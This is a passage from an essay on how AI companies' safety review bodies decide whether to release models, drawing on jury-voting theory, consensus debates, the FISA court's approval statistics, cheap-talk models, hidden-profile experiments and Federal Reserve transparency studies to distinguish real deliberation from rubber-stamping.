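The result depends heavily on the 50% standard. Suppose the reviewers wanted to be 95% sure that the model was safe. Four good signals and one bad one give 93%, which is below that standard, so a reviewer with a bad signal would vote no. Five good signals give nearly 99%, so a reviewer with a good signal would vote yes. Honest voting would then be stable, and unanimity would achieve the expected 0.24%. Reviewers with a standard that high are less exposed to the paradox, but they hold back most safe models.

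Another doubt is whether people reason this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people in a comparable position. When decisions had to be unanimous, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups' decisions did not match the theory.

The voting model's biggest limitation for consensus-based review is that its reviewers never talk. If the five compared their signals honestly before voting, they would all want to release the AI model whenever at least three signals were good. Every vote would be unanimous, and an unsafe AI model would get through 16.3% of the time under either rule. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (2000) added communication to the voting model and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial. For a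 release, a mistrial would be a split vote that leads to more tests instead of a final refusal, so a reviewer risks less by honestly voting "no". In the paper's 1997 draft, he identified conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium in each case, and showed that unanimity then outperforms any other rule.

All this assumes that the reviewers talk honestly, and they may not if some are more cautious than others. When everyone has to approve, the most cautious reviewer decides the outcome. A more enthusiastic colleague then has a reason to keep bad news quiet, because it might lead the cautious reviewer to refuse. Under majority rule, hiding it is less useful because the others could outvote the cautious reviewer. Feddersen said in an interview with Chen (2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*) that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

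Something like the paradox can occur even in a friendly meeting. A reviewer with a vague worry notices that six capable colleagues have raised no objection, concludes that they must have seen good evidence, and says nothing. Some of the six may be silent for the same reason. Asking each reviewer for a written opinion before the discussion would at least reveal those worries.

### Whether reviewers should aim for consensus

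Requiring consensus can improve a recommendation. In the example, the five satisfied reviewers could have recommended an immediate public release by majority vote. Because they had to win over the other two, the group settled on the limited release instead. Consensus also protects a lone specialist. If only one of the seven reviewers understands how attackers get past classifiers, that person has just one vote in seven under majority rule, but under consensus the others have to address the specialist's objection. Consensus also spares reviewers a public defeat. Urfalino argues in *The Rule of Non-Opposition* that the rule suits groups that want to decide without dividing, which is sensible for colleagues who will review another model in a few months.

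The objections to consensus concern what people give up to reach it. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, lists six problems with making consensus the goal of regulatory policy, including imprecise wording, a drift towards the lowest common denominator, and a preference for tractable questions over important ones. A model review could easily show all three. Seven people who cannot agree on whether a classifier is good enough may well agree to recommend "appropriate monitoring", which the chief executive can satisfy with almost anything.

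Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, deny that unanimity makes a group of scientists more trustworthy. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and deliberation is better when it includes a minority that the others cannot simply dismiss. Demanding unanimity gives members a reason to hide their disagreements, which makes the discussion worse and less transparent. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, offers some historical support, pointing to many cases in which science progressed without consensus and concluding that agreement has no special claim to truth.

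Beatty and Moore argue for a different kind of consensus, which they call "deliberative acceptance". Members can accept a position as the group's own, based partly on its substance and partly on how the group reached it, without each being personally convinced. The seven reviewers might report that five consider the classifier adequate and two do not, give the reasons on both sides, and state that all seven accept a limited release as the group's recommendation.

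This seems the better model for a body that advises, because the final authority learns how much doubt is left. But a chief executive who wants to launch can quote the five and ignore the two. Scientists can also leave a question open for years, whereas a company with a launch date will act on that date, and if the default is release, even a carefully recorded disagreement may change nothing. Still, the final authority can only weigh a disagreement it knows about. Gene Thomas, the launch director for Challenger, told the commission that he would not have launched at that temperature if he had known of the engineers' 53-degree limit. That is easy to say afterwards, but he never had the chance to consider the limit, because the only recommendation that left the teleconference was to launch.

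## How to tell deliberation from ratification

A review is deliberative to the extent that different findings or arguments would have changed the decision, and it is ratification if none would have. Nobody can check Gene Thomas's claim that he would have held the Challenger launch, but it is the right kind of claim for judging a review.

### The counterfactual test

In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Dahl measures this kind of influence as the difference between how likely people are to do something when somebody tries to influence them and how likely they are to do it anyway. In his example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1%, the request has no power over him. If the teacher threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, the threat has a power of 0.98.

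The same subtraction works for a model review:

influence = P(release as planned | favourable findings) − P(release as planned | unfavourable findings)

Suppose a chief executive releases models as planned 98% of the time after favourable findings and 90% of the time after unfavourable ones. The review's influence is the difference, 0.08, which is close to ratification. If the second figure were 20%, the influence would be 0.78. Most real reviews probably fall between the extremes.

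Test results can also change a decision without any influence from the reviewers, as when a chief executive reads the staff report and decides to delay deployment before the reviewers meet. Whether the reviewers themselves made a difference depends on whether a different recommendation, given the same test results, would have changed the decision.

Nobody observes the decision on the same release both with and without the review, so an outsider has to rely on indirect evidence. The obvious statistic is how often the final authority follows the advice, which researchers have calculated for drug advisory committees, for example. This rate can overstate reviewers' influence because of what Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. A senator who works out how the Senate will vote and then takes that side looks very influential, because the Senate always seems to agree with him. Reviewers who correctly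 guess what the chief executive wants and recommend it would also have their advice followed every time.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

A lack of refusals, which critics of review bodies often point out, is only modest evidence that a body ratifies rather than deliberates. Suppose one body approves every proposal, while another examines each one carefully but approves 95% because they are so well prepared. The first is certain to approve twenty in a row, and the second has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of doing so. Twenty straight approvals therefore favour ratification by only 1 to 0.36, or 2.8 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 74% confident that the body ratifies.

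If the careful body would have approved only 80% of the proposals, the chance of twenty approvals in a row falls to 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. A body that ratifies everything would then be about 87 times as likely to produce the same record. So the conclusion depends heavily on how many bad proposals the body receives, which the approval record does not show.

A longer record helps, but slowly. With the 95% body as the alternative, it would take 87 approvals in a row to reach odds of 87 to 1, or more than 17 years for a company that reviews five models a year. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats the approvals as independent. Models from the same engineers tend to have similar strengths, so a careful body may approve many in a row for the same good reason.

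A refusal is more informative than an approval. A body that only ratifies approves every proposal as submitted, so one documented refusal, or one change that the proposer did not want, rules out pure ratification. It doesn't rule out a body that approves nearly everything. One refusal among twenty proposals favours a 95% approval rate over a 99% approval rate by only about 2.3 to 1.

### Signs in the record

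Early drafts are often the most useful evidence. If the plan submitted for review gave the public access to the model on launch day, and the final plan delayed access by a month, somebody changed the plan. The order of events helps to show who. Dahl imagines a corporation whose president announces policies that the top officials immediately obey, but an investigator learns that the head of sales had suggested every one of them. Changes can also mislead, because staff can pad a proposal with a feature they are happy to give up. If they withdraw the whole submission, that is stronger evidence of deliberation, unless the project was failing anyway.

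Conditions placed on a deployment are stronger evidence of deliberation when they are more expensive for the company. A month without public sales is expensive, while a monitoring report that staff already write every week adds no expense. Delays are also expensive, but they are less reliable evidence because companies delay products for many reasons and may cite safety even when it wasn't the main one. A launch that happens on time may still follow a serious review if the reviewers raised problems early enough for the engineers to fix them.

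Recorded dissent shows that members felt able to object, but it is little evidence of whether their objections mattered. A company that launched twenty models over the same two reviewers' objections would look much like one whose review process only ratifies launches. In a body that works by consensus, the absence of dissent is no better as evidence, because members can stay silent for many reasons.

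Written reasons help distinguish deliberation from ratification if they address the actual objection. "We considered the concerns about the classifier" could accompany any decision. A reader can tell which finding would have changed the outcome from a reason such as "Attackers needed nine days to break the old version, so the new one must survive nine days before public release." But a good lawyer can write excellent reasons for a decision the chief executive made a month earlier, so it also matters when the drafting began.

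A launch date set before the review suggests ratification, particularly if customers already know the date. But almost every company plans its launches in advance, and some of those plans are provisional. Better evidence is whether the company has ever moved a date because of a review, and whether it warned customers that the date could change.

### A court that almost never says no

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created by Congress in 1978, is a good test of these signs. Intelligence agencies generally need its permission to wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the country. Its eleven judges can refuse, and the government can appeal to a higher court but cannot overrule them itself. The judges have far more formal power than the reviewers at most AI companies, yet critics have long called the court a rubber stamp. If the critics are right, giving reviewers binding power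 is not enough to prevent ratification.

The critics' main evidence is the approval rate. In *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, Clarke counts 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, of which the judges denied eleven. The judges also appeared to modify few requests before approving them. The Federal Bar Association (2016) reports that they did so for 533 out of more than 35,000, or about 1.5%, up to 2013.

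In July 2013, a few weeks after Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance, the court's presiding judge defended the court's work in a letter to the Senate (Walton, 2013). He explained that the government normally sends the court a near-final draft of an application a week before filing. A lawyer on the court's staff examines the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge, who forms a preliminary view. The lawyer tells the government this view, and the government can then add information, change the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. The official statistics covered only final applications, so they didn't show how drafts had been changed or whether any had been dropped.

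In a second letter, in October, Walton (2013) reported that 24.4% of matters over three months had changed in substance because of the court's questions or actions. He conceded that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a judgment call. There were other reasons for caution. Techdirt's *FISA Court Argues To Senate That It's Not A Rubber Stamp* (2013) pointed out that by July the judges knew people were watching them. Steve Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO that the figure was "practically useless" unless people knew what kind of pushback it counted. KBIA (2013), a public radio station, noted that the court's lawyers met the government's as often as two or three times a week, which could look like either scrutiny or close cooperation.

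Since 2015 the law has required the courts to publish their own count, which includes what happened to the drafts. The Department of Justice (2026) published both counts for 2025 side by side. The table adds the same figures for 2024 from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

| Outcome | Final applications, 2025 | Including drafts, 2025 | Including drafts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 257 | 308 |
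| Granted unmodified | 242 | 157 | 228 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 | 64 |
| Denied in part | not given | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first column covers applications for electronic surveillance, and the other two also include applications only for physical searches. One of the 308 applications was still pending at the end of 2024. These differences are small compared with the gap between the two counts for 2025. The court approved 97% of applications without modification under the first count, but only 61% under the second. When a judge objects to a draft and the government changes it before filing, it counts as approved without modification under the first and as modified under the second. A proposal also counts as denied under the second if the government dropped it after learning that the court would not grant it.

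The courts count only substantive changes to the order itself, such as a shorter duration, a new reporting requirement or a different description of the target. They leave out cases in which the government only supplied more facts at a court's request, so even their count understates the courts' influence.

The court has also refused at least one application in a well-documented case. The FBI wanted to use a classified surveillance technique that raised new legal questions, and the court appointed an outside adviser to address them. According to ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, the court denied the application in a January 2025 opinion because the government had not established probable cause.

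All this is hard to reconcile with pure ratification, but it doesn't show how thorough the review is. A judge who shortens a wiretap order has still allowed the wiretap. *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2021) notes that the court also approved the two mass surveillance programmes that Snowden disclosed. The government is ordinarily the only party that appears before the court, and James Robertson, who once sat on it, thought that judges need to hear both sides. The number of modifications can't show what judges would have decided if they had heard both. The argument continues, and in March 2026 MLex (2026) reported that another former chief judge had denied that the court is a rubber stamp.

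Clarke thinks the argument should not rely on the approval rate at all. Requests use up the agencies' time and reputation, and after tens of thousands of them the government's lawyers know what will fail, or the judges tell them in doubtful cases. Even very strict judges would then approve nearly everything that reached them. In the calculation above, the careful body's approval rate would approach 100%, and even 20,000 approvals would be weak evidence of ratification.

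Clarke finds the same pattern in ordinary criminal wiretaps, where only the government appears before the judge. Courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 such requests between 1968 and 2012. The comparison shows that the secret court's approval rate is not unique to it, though Clarke finds credible the objection that the judges in ordinary wiretap cases might be rubber stamps too.

### Good discussion that changes nothing

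Someone with a transcript of the review could try to judge the discussion directly. Political scientists do this for parliaments with the Discourse Quality Index. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) bases the index on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of ideal discussion. For each speech that makes a demand, coders score seven categories. The first three are whether the speaker could take part freely, how fully the speaker justified the demand, and whether the justification appealed to the common good or to a group's interests. The next three cover the speaker's respect for the groups affected, for other people's demands and for counterarguments. The last is whether the speaker tried to find a compromise.

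The score for justification runs from 0 to 3. In a model review, "We should release it" would get a 0. "We should release it, because the testers worked hard" would get a 1, because it gives a reason but doesn't connect it to the conclusion. A complete argument would get a 2, for example one that explains why two days of failed attacks make misuse unlikely. Two complete arguments would get a 3.

Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues. Two coders working separately agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%, so the scores don't depend only on who assigns them. The 56 speeches averaged about 4 out of 6 on a combined scale for justification, the common good and respect for groups. Yet all 56 scored zero for compromise, because every speaker stuck to their initial position.

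The index leaves out sincerity because coders cannot observe it. A reviewer who argues well for a launch she privately opposes would score as high as one who means it. Researchers have also not agreed on which scores separate high quality from low, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out.

Good discussion may also have no effect on the decision. *Discourse quality and political decisions* (2003) examines the German committee that negotiates when the two chambers of parliament disagree about a bill. Better discussion made consensus more likely, but did little to reduce the influence of voting power on the content of the laws. *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures* (Steenbergen, Spörndli and Bächtiger, 2005) similarly reports that unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions typically followed high-quality debate, but that the debate had almost no effect on how egalitarian those decisions were.

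These studies looked at one kind of outcome, so the debates may have improved the laws in other ways. Politicians also arrive with party positions, and reviewers are less likely to have one on a classifier. Even so, the finding is a concern for consensus-based review, because seven people can argue respectfully and reach a real agreement while the chief executive, like a parliamentary majority, does what they were going to do anyway. The 2005 study also found that discussion tended to be better out of public view, which makes its quality harder to check.

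### When proposers anticipate the reviewers

Reviewers may have the most influence on plans that teams never submit. Suppose the imaginary company's product team wanted its model to run code on customers' computers without asking permission, but dropped the idea in the spring because the security reviewer would never accept it. In the autumn the team submits a modest plan, and the reviewers approve it in an hour. In the minutes, the review looks like ratification. But if the team had submitted its original plan, the reviewers would have objected and the company would have changed it, so the review passes the counterfactual test.

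Something like this seems to happen in the British parliament, which has a reputation for passing whatever the government wants. In *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?*, Russell, Gover and Wollter (2016) analysed 4,361 amendments to twelve government bills and more than 120 interviews. They argue that the usual view overlooks parliament's influence before a bill is introduced and after it passes. According to TruePublica's summary of the research, *The Six Faces of Parliamentary Power*, the government acknowledges in its own guide for officials the need to prepare "possible concessions and fallback positions". This also makes changed submissions harder to interpret as evidence, because proposers had already planned to concede some of the changes that reviewers win. These may still be real concessions if the proposers would not have made them without a review.

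A review body that approves everything can always claim that its reputation keeps bad proposals away. To test that claim, an investigator could look for abandoned drafts and for messages that mention the reviewers. The investigator could also check whether proposals became bolder after a strict reviewer left, or in areas that the review did not cover. Outsiders seldom get such documents, whether they are studying an internal committee or a shared body like Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board.

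The claim is more believable if the reviewers have occasionally refused something, since otherwise staff have little reason to fear them. In an advisory system, the claim also depends on staff expecting the chief executive to side with the reviewers. Otherwise, staff only need to anticipate the chief executive's decision.

Even when staff do anticipate reviewers' objections, the model doesn't always become safer. Staff who learn that a certain test result alarms reviewers can fix the problem or stop running the test. Both lead to quick approvals, and reviewers who see only the staff report may be unable to tell which happened.

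## Why members of an advisory body speak up or stay silent

Reviewers, like the staff who write the proposals, anticipate how others will react. Each reviewer knows that the chief executive can ignore the recommendation, and considers this when deciding what to say and how strongly to say it.

### When the chief executive expects exaggeration

Suppose all seven reviewers are slightly more cautious than the chief executive, who knows it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this kind of situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An adviser knows something that the decision-maker doesn't and sends a message about it, and the decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both. If their preferences differ, the adviser cannot credibly pass on everything. The adviser can at most report which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the further apart their preferences are, the fewer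 ranges there can be.

A simple case shows why. A model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the reviewers know it. The chief executive wants to delay the release by that fraction of a year, so for a model with a danger of 0.5 they want a six-month delay. The reviewers always want the delay to be 0.1 of a year (about five weeks) longer. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the delay it wants and the actual delay.

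When the danger is 0.5, the reviewers want a delay of 0.6, so they would report 0.6 if the chief executive took their figures at face value. A chief executive who foresees this will subtract 0.1. The reviewers would then report 0.7, and so on, so no exact figure is credible.

A cruder report can be. Say the reviewers report only "low" or "high", with the line between them at *a*. After "low", the chief executive knows only that the danger is between 0 and *a*, and picks the middle, *a*/2. After "high", the middle is (1 + *a*)/2. For the reviewers to have no reason to lie, the delay they want at the line itself, *a* + *b*, where *b* is their bias, must be exactly halfway between those two responses:

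*a* + *b* = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at a danger of 0.3. The chief executive delays the release by 0.15 of a year (about eight weeks) if the reviewers say "low" and by 0.65 (about eight months) if they say "high". At a danger of 0.25, the reviewers want a delay of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so they truthfully say "low". At a danger of 0.35, they want a delay of 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so they truthfully say "high".

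The reviewers are therefore honest, but "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so the chief executive cannot tell a moderately worrying model from a terrible one. A third category would be credible only with a bias below 1/12, or one month. At a bias of 0.25, or three months, the line reaches zero, so the reviewers would call every model dangerous and the chief executive would learn nothing from them.

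This leaves both sides worse off. The chief executive's average loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with the two-category report. If the chief executive let the reviewers set the delay, the loss would be only 0.01, because they know the danger and overshoot by 0.1. So keeping the final say here leads to worse decisions, even by the executive's own standards, than giving it up. This result holds only if the reviewers know the danger exactly and have a small bias. It also concerns the power to set the delay, which is broader than a veto.

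Real reviewers can show their evidence, which the model rules out. A log of a successful attack on a classifier is hard to exaggerate. The model fits better when reviewers offer a judgment that nobody can check, such as how far a determined attacker might get in a year. Reviewers who will assess another AI system in a few months also have their credibility to protect. Still, the company faces a tradeoff in choosing reviewers, because like-minded ones can tell the chief executive more but are less likely to press for anything the chief executive would resist.

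### Looking competent

Reviewers also care about their own standing. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, model a committee whose members each have private information about a project, which they can share before voting. The members want the project to turn out well, but they also want to seem well informed. Visser and Swank show that wanting to seem well informed leads the committee to present a united front.

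Well-informed people tend to agree because they all see the same truth, so disagreement makes reviewers look bad. Suppose two good reviewers each judge correctly whether a model is safe 90% of the time, and two poor ones 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the good pair will agree in 82% of cases and the poor pair in 52%. If a chief executive thinks the company is equally likely to have hired either pair, and then sees the two reviewers disagree, he or she should put the chance that they are the good pair at only 27%. The reviewers might therefore prefer to settle the matter in private, even if the chief executive would decide better after hearing both sides.

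Reviewers' concern for their reputations may sometimes count against a launch. In Visser and Swank's model, this concern makes whichever decision looked unconventional beforehand more attractive. If the same is true at a company that releases nearly everything on schedule, reviewers anxious to look expert might recommend a delay slightly too often.

Near-unanimous votes can also hide disagreement. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, nearly always adopted the proposals of Alan Greenspan, its chair from 1987 to 2006. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) examined transcripts of the committee's discussions under Greenspan. The official dissent rate was 7.5%, but in discussion members disagreed about the short-term interest rate around 30% of the time. Meade cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent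 rate was 40% in the justices' private conference votes and 9% in their official decisions. Customs around official dissent differ, though, and at the Bank of England the rate averaged 17% over several years from mid-1998.

The members of those committees at least heard the disagreement themselves. Often a group never hears the fact that would have changed its mind, even though nobody meant to hide it.

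### Facts that only one reviewer knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had four bad points. Candidate A also had eight good points and four that didn't matter much, while B and C each had four good points and eight that didn't matter much. Each student read the candidates' descriptions alone, handed them back, and then met in a group of four to decide.

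In 18 of the groups, every member had read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38, each member had read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members had read the same two. Together, the four members still had every fact they needed to see that A was best, but only 18% of these groups chose it. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because nobody can see the best option until the members combine what they know.

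The experimenters had warned the students that others in the group might know things they didn't, but discussion did not help. In one version, the descriptions made B look best to most members, and support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Members remembered more good points about the winner after the discussion than before, although most of them had already read those points.

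Stasser and Titus give two reasons why a fact known to only one member may not come up in a group's discussion. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that many people know has more chances to be mentioned. If each of seven reviewers independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all seven will come up 92% of the time (1 − 0.7⁷), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

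This was one experiment with students who had nothing at stake, but the result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. In the original experiment, the ratio was between four and five. Larger groups tended to have longer discussions but spent a greater part of them on shared information.

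Paying people to decide well doesn't solve the problem either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) rated each candidate's characteristics numerically, so that nobody could disagree about what counted as good, and paid people for finding the best candidate. The groups did worse than if they had guessed. This seems to be partly because people forget much of what they have read before they can share it. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons let senior executives look up facts about job candidates for themselves, and their groups also talked more about facts everyone had found than about facts only one person had found.

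Even when members share all the facts, they may not reach the best decision. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about candidates and then a written record of a discussion in which every fact came up. Participants still hardly ever found the best candidate, because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed.

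In a model review, the shared information is mostly the staff report. All seven reviewers have read it, so the meeting will mostly cover its contents, leaving less time for something only the security reviewer knows, such as how a similar classifier failed at a previous employer. Mentioning it may also do little for that reviewer's standing. The National Communication Association, a scholarly society, notes that group members who bring up shared information seem more competent to their colleagues, who can confirm it. Colleagues may react less warmly to a fact they can't check.

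The danger is probably smaller in a typical review than in the experiments, because the researchers arranged the facts so that the shared ones pointed to the wrong answer. If the staff report is accurate and complete, neglecting what individual reviewers know will do little harm. The neglect matters most when the report is misleading, which is also when a company most needs its reviewers.

The instructions a group receives seem to make some difference. Mempowered, a blog about memory research, describes a review of studies covering about 4,800 groups, which found that teams communicated better when asked to find the correct or best answer than when asked to reach consensus. This is a reason to ask reviewers what the evidence shows before asking what they can all accept.

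### Groupthink

The best-known explanation for bad group decisions is groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word in 1972 for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. One of his main cases was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers had accepted with little open opposition.

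A bad unanimous decision by a review body is weak evidence of groupthink. The students in the hidden-profile experiments were in randomly assembled groups that met only once and had little loyalty to protect, yet they still agreed on the wrong candidate. Janis also studied historical decisions, so he knew how each one had turned out before he looked for symptoms of groupthink.

Tests of whether disagreement helps groups decide well have had mixed results. Stasser and Titus, who cite Janis on the value of conflict, expected groups to do better if half the members had information favouring B and half had information favouring C. Only 12% of those groups chose A, the best option, against 24% of groups whose members all had information favouring B, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Klocke (2007) found that groups made better decisions when their members started with different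 preferences, but only when the experimenter had not also intervened to improve the discussion. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, summarising a 2004 review, lists disagreement and less groupthink among the features of groups that share more of what only one member knows.

A detail in the 1985 experiment may help explain the mixed results. Seven groups found the hidden best candidate, A, and in all seven at least two members had favoured A from the start. Disagreement may do little good unless somebody already leans towards the right answer, and having an ally may help, though seven groups are too few to be sure. In the imaginary company, two reviewers distrusted the repaired classifier, and either of them alone might have found it much harder to hold out against the other six.

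### When members learn that their words will be public

Reviewers may also speak differently if they think outsiders will one day read what they said. The Federal Reserve created a test of this by accident. Its staff had taped the rate-setting committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, as Congressman Henry Gonzalez put pressure on the Fed, most members learned that typed transcripts had been kept in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended this to future meetings, with a five-year delay. This makes it possible to compare how the same people spoke before and after they knew their words would be published.

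Alan Greenspan told Congress that publishing transcripts of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" in place of real debate. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this on 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after the Fed decided to publish. In an earlier version of the paper, they report the effect for both the current interest rate and the likely direction of future policy.

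Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs. They used software to measure what 19 members said in the four years before the discovery and the four years after. In the first main part of each meeting, members gave prepared views of the economy and Greenspan said little. In the second, Greenspan opened by proposing what to do with interest rates, and the others responded.

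Interest rates and the economy also changed during those eight years, so simply comparing before and after could mislead. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newer members have less established reputations, so publicity should affect them more. The table gives the average change and the extra change for a member with 20 fewer years of experience at the Fed, both as a percentage of the average before the discovery.

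| Measure | Average change | Extra change for a newer member |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, discussion of the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, discussion of rates | +45% | +78% |
| Words spoken, discussion of rates | +30% | no significant difference |
| Separate statements, discussion of rates | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, discussion of rates | −29% | −52% |

Members evidently came better prepared and had less of a conversation. After the change, newer members brought more data and a wider range of topics to the first part of the meeting than veterans did. In the second part, once they knew what Greenspan wanted, they kept to a narrower range of topics and became less likely to voice dissent. Lawrence Roos, a former president of one of the Fed's regional banks, had described the motive years before, saying that a young president with a career to think of tends to be "more moderate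 in his opposition to Governors".

To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics each member raised in the first part turned up in what other members said in the second. They found that newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly over Greenspan, and concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

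That conclusion is plausible but not secure. A member can raise a topic that the chair then discusses without changing the decision. The finding on dissent also depends on how dissent is measured. Hansen and colleagues estimated it from the topics people discussed, but when they used Meade and Stasavage's record of who disagreed, they found no significant difference between newer members and veterans. After 1993 the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections, though this should affect newcomers and veterans alike.

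The disagreement may have moved to conversations before the meeting. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that experts who must publish their transcripts will arrange to meet privately beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor in the 1990s, recalled that Greenspan would visit the other governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such conversations explain their results, because the results get stronger when they exclude the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan.

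Less dissent need not mean worse advice. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) estimate how often members recommended the right policy between 1970 and 2008. They find that publicity reduced dissent on average but made correct recommendations more likely overall, with better recommendations in recessions and worse ones in booms. They attribute this to members suppressing their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates in order to seem competent and unbiased. These estimates rely on a detailed model of what members knew and wanted, so they are less direct than a count of questions, but they do suggest that some of the lost dissent had little value.

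An AI company could expect a similar effect if it told its reviewers that a regulator might read the minutes. The reviewers, especially the newest, would probably bring more data and ask fewer awkward questions. The extra data could help a safety review, but a question such as "Did anyone test this after Tuesday's change?" may be more useful than another page of figures.

### Whether people speak more freely without a veto

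One argument for advisory review is that reviewers speak more candidly without a veto. No single objection stops a deployment, so a reviewer can mention a half-formed worry without costing the company a month of sales. Colleagues also have less reason to be careful about what they tell reviewers.

The theory partly supports this, because without a veto, enthusiastic colleagues have less reason to keep bad news from the most cautious reviewer. But according to Visser and Swank, members who care about their reputations manipulate information if their preferences are far from those of the person with the decisive vote, and removing the veto makes the chief executive that person. Enthusiasts can then be frank, but cautious reviewers have a reason to exaggerate. Whether more of the truth comes out with or without a veto depends on who holds the important information and how far their preferences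 are from the decision-maker's.

Evidence from the Federal Reserve suggests that people speak more freely when what they say has less effect, though the evidence is indirect because no single member of its committee can block a decision. Members disagreed in discussion, where remarks commit nobody to anything, about four times as often as they dissented officially.

But opposing the person in charge can hurt even a member who has no power to block a decision. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2026) found from past Fed discussions that members who dissented had much less influence at later meetings, which gave other members a reason to go along with the chair. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the University of Texas at Austin's summary of the research, reports that the chair's preference passes almost one-for-one into the decision. A reviewer who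 expects to need the chief executive's goodwill for the next model could reasonably stay silent for the same reason, with or without a veto.

Candour is also of limited use if nobody acts on it. All twelve presidents of the Fed's regional banks attend the meetings and speak, but only five vote at any time, and most of them take turns voting. Researchers can therefore compare the influence of presidents who only speak with that of presidents who also vote. *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?* (Fos and Xu, 2025) identifies meetings at which economic conditions in the voting presidents' districts significantly affected the interest rate the committee set, while conditions in the other districts had no effect. The non-voting presidents may have spoken frankly, but their local knowledge apparently had little influence until they could vote.

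That is hard to reconcile with an all-powerful chair, who would have no reason to care which presidents were voting that year. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* argues that the chair's proposal always passes because the chair designs it to pass, and that it may not be what the chair would have preferred. If this is right, voting members influence the proposal before anyone objects to it, and the chair can more easily disregard those without a vote. A chief executive who needs nobody's vote has even less reason to design a release plan around the reviewers' views.

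A reviewer deciding whether to speak weighs the consequences of being wrong or unpopular against the chance of changing the outcome. Removing the veto reduces both. It probably helps most with early, uncertain worries, which a reviewer might hesitate to raise if doing so automatically stopped a launch. It should help least with a firm conclusion that the chief executive doesn't want to hear. The Challenger engineers argued openly while their company's objection could still stop the launch, but stayed silent once their managers had decided.

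## What advisory bodies outside frontier AI have achieved

Reviewers at AI companies rarely disagree with a chief executive in public, so it is hard to tell how often their advice prevails. Some advisory bodies in other fields have left records that outsiders can check. The committees that advise the FDA, the US drug regulator, have the most extensive records. The companies Axon and Meta have also set up outside boards whose history is partly public, and researchers have interviewed staff about less visible boards inside other organisations.

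### How often the FDA follows its advisers

When the FDA wants outside advice on a drug, it can convene a committee of medical and scientific experts, along with people who represent patients, the community and industry. The committee normally meets in public, hears from the drug's maker and FDA staff, and discusses the evidence. It usually votes on questions that the FDA has written, but the agency does not have to follow the vote.

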